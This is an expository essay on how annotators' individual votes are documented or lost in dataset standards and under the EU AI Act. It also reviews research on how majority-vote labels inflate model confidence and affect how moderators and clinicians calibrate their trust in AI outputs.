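Researchers have proposed several standard forms for this information, and *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of the best known. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed for language data in 2018, describe the people behind a dataset, including the annotators' backgrounds. Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues, are a longer list of open-ended questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, and how its makers collect, process, distribute and maintain it.

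CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues published in 2022, is a set of questions about annotation for dataset makers. The questions cover how they worded the task, chose the annotators and the platform, and analysed disagreement. Another question is how the annotators' individual answers relate to the final labels. A project can answer it in one sentence ("we took the majority of three") without releasing any of the annotators' answers.

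Data statements, datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets are written for people to read, while Croissant is a machine-readable format that lists a dataset's files and columns in a standard way. NeurIPS has required Croissant descriptions for new datasets since 2025, according to Winata and colleagues. An extension to Croissant adds fields for details such as the annotation procedure, the number of annotations per item and the annotators' demographics, but these fields describe the dataset as a whole. Croissant can also describe a table of individual votes if a project publishes one, but a file with one voted label per item is equally valid.

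*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) goes further for medical images. Its standard attaches a small file to each annotation, such as the outline of a tumour on a scan. The file has fields for the annotator's identity and qualifications, the tool and its version, the date, the minutes spent, whether the work was manual or automated, and who reviewed it. It must include at least the annotator's name or code and either the date or the tool. A program checks the dataset against 21 rules.

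Muthu and Shalen scored four widely used medical collections on five details: the annotator's identity, the annotator's qualifications, the tool, the date and the review. The collections averaged 8% of the possible points. Scores were bound to be low, because the collections are older than the standard and the standard's designers chose the scale, but the missing details are basic.

Muthu and Shalen's own example shows that a record can look complete and still omit the judgements. LIDC-IDRI is a collection of chest scans on which four radiologists separately outlined nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Muthu and Shalen converted 100 of the scans to their format. They merged the outlines by keeping every point that at least half of the radiologists had marked, and dropped any nodule that only one had outlined. No outlined nodule remained on 11 scans. Those scans are still in the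 sets for training and testing models, where a careless user could assume that no radiologist saw anything on them.

The converted collection passes all 21 checks. It includes figures for how closely the radiologists' outlines overlapped, but only one merged outline file per annotated scan. The original collection met just 27% of the standard's requirements, but it contains the four separate readings.

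| Scheme | Form | What it records about labels | Individual judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Text | Who the annotators were | Not included |
| Datasheets | Answers to open questions | How the makers collected and processed the data | Not included |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Answers to questions about annotation | Task, annotators, platform, analysis of disagreement | Described, not included |
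| Croissant | Machine-readable description | Columns of the dataset; optional facts about annotation | Only if the project publishes them as data |
| VIDS | Machine-readable file for each annotation | Annotator, tool, date, review | Possible, but a merged annotation also passes |

None of the five schemes requires a project to keep individual votes. To preserve them, a project has to publish them as data, as in the third of Prabhakaran and colleagues' four levels. It can then use one of the schemes to describe them.

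### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that mentions annotation directly. Its Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable practices for managing training and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from, preparation steps such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation", and the assumptions behind the data, especially about what the data are supposed to measure.

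That last requirement may matter most for contested labels. A company would have to decide whether "unsuitable" means that an applicant failed a written criterion or that most of the recruiters it asked disliked the application. "Aggregation" could include merging several people's votes or mean only pooling data from different sources. Either way, Article 10 doesn't mention individual votes, so a company could plausibly comply by describing its voting rule and deleting the votes.

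According to VDE, a German technical association, Annex IV of the Act requires a company's technical documentation to include the origin of each dataset and the procedures for labelling and cleaning it. VDE also says that Article 10 requires data to be "free of errors". It is unclear how that applies when three out of ten annotators sincerely disagree with the rest. A company that kept a record of their reasons could more easily argue that their votes weren't errors.

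These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay to the rules for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

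Technical standards are supposed to spell out what companies must do, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The others were still in development and could require more detail about labels.

Much of the annotation discussed so far falls outside Article 10. A filter for abusive comments is not normally a high-risk system, and the general-purpose models behind chatbots have been subject to separate rules since August 2025. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps an exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. But a company that builds a high-risk product on an academic dataset will have to document labelling procedures that the academics may never have written down.

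### Privacy, secrecy and cost

As with the DICES conversations, a detailed record can identify the people in it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce passages from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Fourteen annotators had judged online attacks in comments from Singapore, and the paper gives only totals for their nationalities, ethnicities, languages, ages and genders. Five of them gave an ethnicity that nobody else on the team shared, but readers can't connect them to particular votes from the totals.

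Exact times can also identify people. In the invented record, a manager who knows who was working at 14:03 on 5 March can identify A07, so the project might publish only the dates. The right amount of detail also depends on the job. A radiologist may expect to sign a diagnosis, whereas a crowdworker who judges political insults has good reasons to stay anonymous. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want more demographic reporting for subjective tasks, but they add that researchers shouldn't collect sensitive details when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

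Hohensinner and colleagues write that major developers of language models hide the origins of their data for economic reasons, and instructions for annotators can reveal what a company is trying to improve. These are reasons not to publish records, but a company can still keep them and show them to a regulator or an outside auditor in confidence. A company that buys labels can also require the records by contract. Muthu and Shalen suggest that buyers accept a dataset only if it passes their automatic checks.

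Keeping votes takes little storage. At 100 characters per judgement, ten votes on each of 100,000 comments come to about 100 megabytes. Writing down recruitment, pay and changes to the instructions takes staff time, but reconstructing them later takes more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and checking the details of 72 annotation tasks from finished papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task, and many of the details were missing from the papers.

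Winata and colleagues raise a different objection, that dataset users seldom consult datasheets. They blame the open-ended format, and add that authors often fill in conference forms vaguely and reviewers lack the time to check them. They propose scoring datasets against fixed criteria, partly with language models. Software can check whether a field is empty, but it can't easily tell whether the entry is true or useful. For example, the original lung scan project anonymised its readers, so the converted scans give the annotator's identity as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel", which passes the check. Muthu and Shalen defend this by saying their standard makes gaps visible and doesn't guarantee quality.

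Low readership is a good reason to keep the prose short, but a weaker reason to discard the table of votes. Few users of ImageNet would have opened such a table when the dataset was new, but Cheng, Asi and Duchi needed one years later for a question that ImageNet's creators had no reason to anticipate.

### When a model made the label

When a language model produces labels, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and version, the prompt and decision rules, how the researchers handled long inputs, the settings that control randomness, and how they checked the results. With those details and continued access to the model, another researcher can repeat the labelling. However, a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Researchers can guard against losing access by saving the original outputs and, if the model is downloadable, the model itself.

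Some machine-made labels also depend on human judgment. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. A label could be wrong because the radiologist misread the X-ray or because the software misread the report. To tell which, a user needs the report or a record of what the software found in it. Muthu and Shalen gave CheXpert zero out of five points for provenance in their comparison.

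The model's own training is harder to document. A chatbot's label of "not abusive" may reflect the preferences of the annotators who trained its reward model, and their instructions, pay and disagreements are usually secret. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training a new model on such output adds a second layer of unknown sources. A project can't recover this information, but it can mark the labels as machine-made and name the model, so that later users can remove or replace them if the model turns out to be biased.

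A project can also compare a sample of the model's labels with new human judgements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this in their audit, which itself consists of machine-made labels. They published the full prompt and had Gemini copy out the passage behind each number it extracted. Their human answers were new, so Gemini couldn't have learned them in training. When a project tests a model against an old public dataset, the model may have already seen the answers, and nobody outside the company can check without a record of its training data.

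## Whether people can rely on a model's stated confidence

People who use a model rarely see how annotators labelled its training data. A content moderator may see only a comment and the words "92% abusive", and has to decide how much to trust that number.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with machines such as autopilots in *Trust in automation*. They call trust that exceeds a system's abilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short "distrust". When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

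A model's calibration and a person's trust calibration can fail separately. A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence is well calibrated, but a moderator who accepts every answer without reading the comment relies on it too much. Another model might report 92% confidence and also be right 70% of the time. A moderator who has checked a few hundred of its answers and learned to treat "92%" as 70% has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model.

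Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People may trust a system but have no time to use it. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings, the drivers' reported trust had no significant effect on how much they relied on the estimates. *Why not both?* (2023) reports that in trials where people switched their answers, trust scores were about 6% higher and reliance scores 33% higher. Switching is a sign of reliance, so some of the difference in reliance was inevitable. Still, asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

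### Four links from a vote to a decision

Combining annotators' votes could lead a moderator to rely too much on a model, but only if four things happen:

1. Voting makes the model's confidence higher than the share of annotators who agree with it.
2. The product shows that confidence to the moderator.
3. The moderator takes it to be the chance that the model is right.
4. The moderator acts on it.

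The claim that majority voting inflates a model's confidence has a solid mathematical basis and some support from experiments on real votes, though mostly with small models and datasets. Inflated confidence can still fall as annotators disagree more, but not by enough. With panels of eleven, confidence would be over 99.9% when 90% of people find a comment abusive, and 92% when 70% do. The results of *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) therefore don't necessarily contradict the claim. In all three of its datasets, models trained on majority votes were less confident about items on which annotators disagreed more.

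Whether a moderator sees the model's score depends on the product. Perspective API, described in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, offers toxicity scores to help moderators review comments, and the New York Times has used a moderation tool built on it. A tool can also use the scores only to sort comments or to hide the worst ones automatically, so nobody has to interpret a percentage. Developers may also recalibrate the scores before anyone sees them.

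Several experiments have tested how people interpret and act on a model's confidence, but none appears to have tested how the way a project combines its labels affects that confidence and, in turn, what users do.

### A moderator sees "92% abusive"

Suppose 70% of annotators would call the comment abusive, and the model learned from majority votes of eleven people. Its 92% then accurately predicts how often a majority of such a panel would vote "abusive". The moderator may instead think that 92% of readers would find the comment abusive, which is 22 points too high. Or she may think there is a 92% chance that the comment breaks the platform's rule, which is a separate question.

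The misunderstanding matters only if it changes what she does. Suppose her platform wants to follow readers' opinions, and considers it four times as bad to remove a comment that a reader finds harmless as to leave up one that a reader finds abusive. If we give those mistakes costs of 4 and 1, the expected costs per reader are:

| Share of readers who find it abusive | Cost of removing it | Cost of leaving it up |
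|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 | 0.70 |

Removing the comment is better only if more than 80% of readers find it abusive. A moderator who believes the 92% will remove it, but the actual figure is about 70%, so she should leave it up. Over 1,000 comments like this one, she would expect a randomly chosen reader to disagree with 80 removals, but the actual number would be about 300. If wrongly removing a comment were as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold would be 50%, and she would remove the comment at either 70% or 92%.

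She may not discover the problem through experience. If the platform checks her decisions against new majority votes of eleven people, the votes will match her decisions 92% of the time, and the model's confidence will seem justified. To see the problem, she would need to know how individual readers judge the comments.

Even the 70% depends on who the readers are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about social media comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. On a site with many such users, leaving the comment up might be the wrong decision.

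### When the confidence is ten points too high

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

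Only 11 of the 42 people in the 80% group noticed that the AI was overconfident. The group's rate of misuse, meaning adoption of the AI's bad advice, was 41%, compared with 28% in the well-calibrated group. The AI's help still improved the group's accuracy, but by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the well-calibrated group.

Understated confidence was similarly harmful. The 60% group rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy improved by only 6.5 points. A company that lowered all of its model's confidence percentages as a precaution could make its users' decisions worse.

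Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, who first practised with the AI and were told whether it was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and which of its answers were right. This time 31 of the 42 people in the overconfident group recognised that the AI was overconfident, and misuse fell. But their average trust in the AI's predictions also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on the study's scale, although the AI was as accurate as before. They rejected more of its good advice, and the overall results did not improve.

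These experiments support the idea that people often believe a model's stated confidence and act on it. But the photographs had known answers, and the overconfidence came from the researchers' design, not from combining votes. The 10-point gap was also less than half the moderator's 22-point gap, and a larger gap might be easier to notice or do more harm.

### Specialists make different mistakes

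Trained specialists may give a model too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities for each condition. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing them improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure.

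Besides underweighting the AI, the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own judgment, even though both were based on the same X-ray. A moderator could make the same mistake. Suppose she is 70% sure that a comment is abusive, the model's stated confidence is also 70%, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the two estimates were independent, the odds of abuse would be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to one, a probability of 84%. But if both estimates are based on the same insult, the model's agreement adds little, and she should stay close to 70%. If the model's stated confidence is inflated to 92%, wrongly assuming independence gives 96%.

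Combined labels also affect how researchers measure whether trust is justified. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. They acknowledge that this opinion may not be exactly right, but argue that patients would probably benefit from diagnoses closer to it. They also got similar results when they constructed the standard in other ways. Even so, a radiologist who correctly disagreed with the five specialists would have been counted as wrong.

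### Showing people how the data were labelled

Information about the training labels might help people judge a model before they use it. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this with 430 people and a website that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. (There was no AI behind it.) They varied three things, which made 24 versions of the experiment:

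- **Labelling quality (two versions).** The sample of labelled faces was either entirely correct or half wrong.
- **Who did the labelling (four versions).** Participants watched a crowdworker label faces, saw a labelling feature they couldn't use, received an invitation to label some faces, or had to label some.
- **The system's performance (three versions).** Participants saw no results, four correct results, or two correct results for White faces and two wrong ones for Black faces.

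People who saw accurate labels found the training data more credible, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. It didn't matter who had done the labelling. But bias in the results changed the effect on cognitive trust, which is the belief that a system is competent and reliable. Among people who had watched a crowdworker, accurate labels raised cognitive trust by an estimated 1.35 points on a seven-point scale when they saw no results, 0.66 when they saw correct results and 0.04 when they saw biased ones. (These estimates cover only the effect that came through the data's credibility.)

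When the results were biased, accurate labels no longer made people think the system was more competent, but they still raised people's stated willingness to follow its advice by 1.39 points. Chen and Sundar warn that this could lead people to overtrust a system that makes obvious errors. They measured willingness with a questionnaire, so we don't know how many people would actually have followed the advice.

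Chen and Sundar also discuss Chen's research on showing people how racially diverse the training images or their annotators were. This information affected what people expected of a system and how much they trusted it. People who expected the system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing biased results. But if a project combines its labels by majority vote, an accurate notice about the annotators' diversity could still mislead users about whose views the model had learned.

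### More trust or better-placed trust

A display that increases trust doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. A user might respond in any of these ways:

| What the user sees | Right answers followed (of 70) | Wrong answers followed (of 30) | All answers followed | User's final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
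| The model's answer only | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| The answer and a reassuring notice | 68 | 28 | 96 | 70 |
| The answer and a clue to possible errors | 63 | 9 | 72 | 84 |

The notice makes the user follow the model more often but doesn't improve the final answers, because the user accepts more of the model's mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. The clue makes the user follow the model less often overall but raises the number of right answers to 84. The notice would look better in a study that measured only how much the user trusts the model.

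Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's ability. Labels chosen by vote can make good resolution harder, because the model may report over 90% confidence for comments with quite different levels of agreement among labelers.

### Language models and feedback

Language models often don't state their confidence accurately, though accurate percentages would solve part of the problem. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2025 and earlier to state their confidence on a range of tasks. Their average confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

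The size and direction of the error depended on the task, so users can't correct for it by subtracting nine points. The models were overconfident about difficult logic questions, but most were underconfident about science trivia. On the hardest version of a task about predicting how long people live, their stated confidence averaged 34% when the true probability was about 10%. Models designed to reason through problems were better calibrated on that task than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

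A persuasive argument may influence people more than an accurate confidence percentage does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much this history affected participants' reliance on the model.

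When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which assistant had been misleading them.

The questions were unusually hard. Students in an earlier test got only 47% right with two answers to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Real assistants also don't normally argue for wrong answers on purpose. But the result suggests that people need to find out when a model was wrong before they can adjust their trust in it. When readers disagree about a comment, there may be no correct answer to check the model against.

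People who do notice errors respond in different ways. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of whom used language models, about plausible but false answers. They found that 49% said such errors hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. One person trusted the answers completely when mistakes were acceptable, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to demand a higher probability before acting on a model's answer when more is at stake, as in the moderator's case, even though the model is no less reliable then.

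### What a product could show instead

For the comment that annotators split over seven to three, a product could show any of the following:

| Display | Example | What it tells the moderator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage | "92% abusive" | How sure the model is | She may misunderstand what the percentage measures |
| The split | "About 7 in 10 readers would call this abusive" | How far people disagree | She doesn't know why they disagree |
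| The reason | "Some readers see this phrase as banter" | What to check | The reason may be wrong, or too persuasive |
| A refusal | "No recommendation" | That she must decide for herself | She may take it to mean "not abusive" |

Showing how the labelers' votes split seems the safest minimum, because it tells the user what is being counted. A product can show this only if its model has learned from individual votes or label distributions, and the product should name the group that supplied them.

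Sleep medicine already has a display of this kind. Specialists divide a night's recording into short segments and assign each one a sleep stage. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) describes a system that gives the probability of every stage for each segment, and a single stage chosen by majority rule. Specialists disagree often enough to justify the extra detail. They all agreed on only 46% of segments in recordings scored by six specialists, and on only 32% in recordings scored by twelve. The lower figure doesn't mean that those recordings were harder to score, because larger groups are less likely to be unanimous even if their members are equally consistent.

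The effect of showing uncertainty is hard to predict, so a company would have to test its own display with its users. *Missing Pieces* predicted that drivers would trust and rely on the earnings tool less if it showed a range instead of a single estimate. It concluded that different ways of presenting uncertainty don't affect trust and reliance uniformly.

Explaining a disagreement gives a moderator something to investigate. If the model flags a phrase as possible banter, she can check whether the two people know each other. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2020) explored this approach in *Ambiguity-aware AI assistants for medical data analysis*. Schaekermann's dissertation, *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (2020), describes how such assistants flag ambiguous cases and explain the ambiguity. It reports evidence that they can help users decide which cases need attention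 and trust the assistant's classifications. The first benefit is more valuable, because trust can increase without becoming more justified.

These assistants were simulations based on real discussions among annotators, so the research doesn't show that a model could produce equally good explanations by itself. In a separate experiment from the dissertation, ten medical generalists read specialists' discussions of difficult cases, and their understanding and diagnostic accuracy improved significantly. This is promising evidence for keeping annotators' reasons, though the sample was small.

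A second model can also supply the case against a prediction. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) reports an experiment in which 178 people tried to spot deception with a model's help. People who saw a second model's opposing explanation alongside the first model's agreed with the first model's prediction less often than people who saw only the first explanation. They were also less likely to over-rely on it. Arguments for and against from the same model didn't have the same effect. People who saw the second model's explanation also reported the least trust. For the moderator, the method might work best on comments that divide people, because seeing a counterargument on every comment could also make her doubt correct predictions.

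Refusing to answer is the most drastic option. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested it with 259 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable ones. The figures below cover only the diagnoses for which the AI's predictions were unreliable:

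| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the unreliable predictions prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but clinicians missed more conditions and wrongly diagnosed fewer than they had without AI. The increase in missed diagnoses wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. The researchers had also chosen the unreliable predictions by hand, using the known diagnoses. A real system would have to identify them without that knowledge, and would probably show clinicians more of them.

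When the model gave no answer, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. A moderator who sees "no recommendation" might similarly assume a comment is harmless. Clearer wording could help, but Jabbour and colleagues made clinicians confirm that they understood the message before they began.
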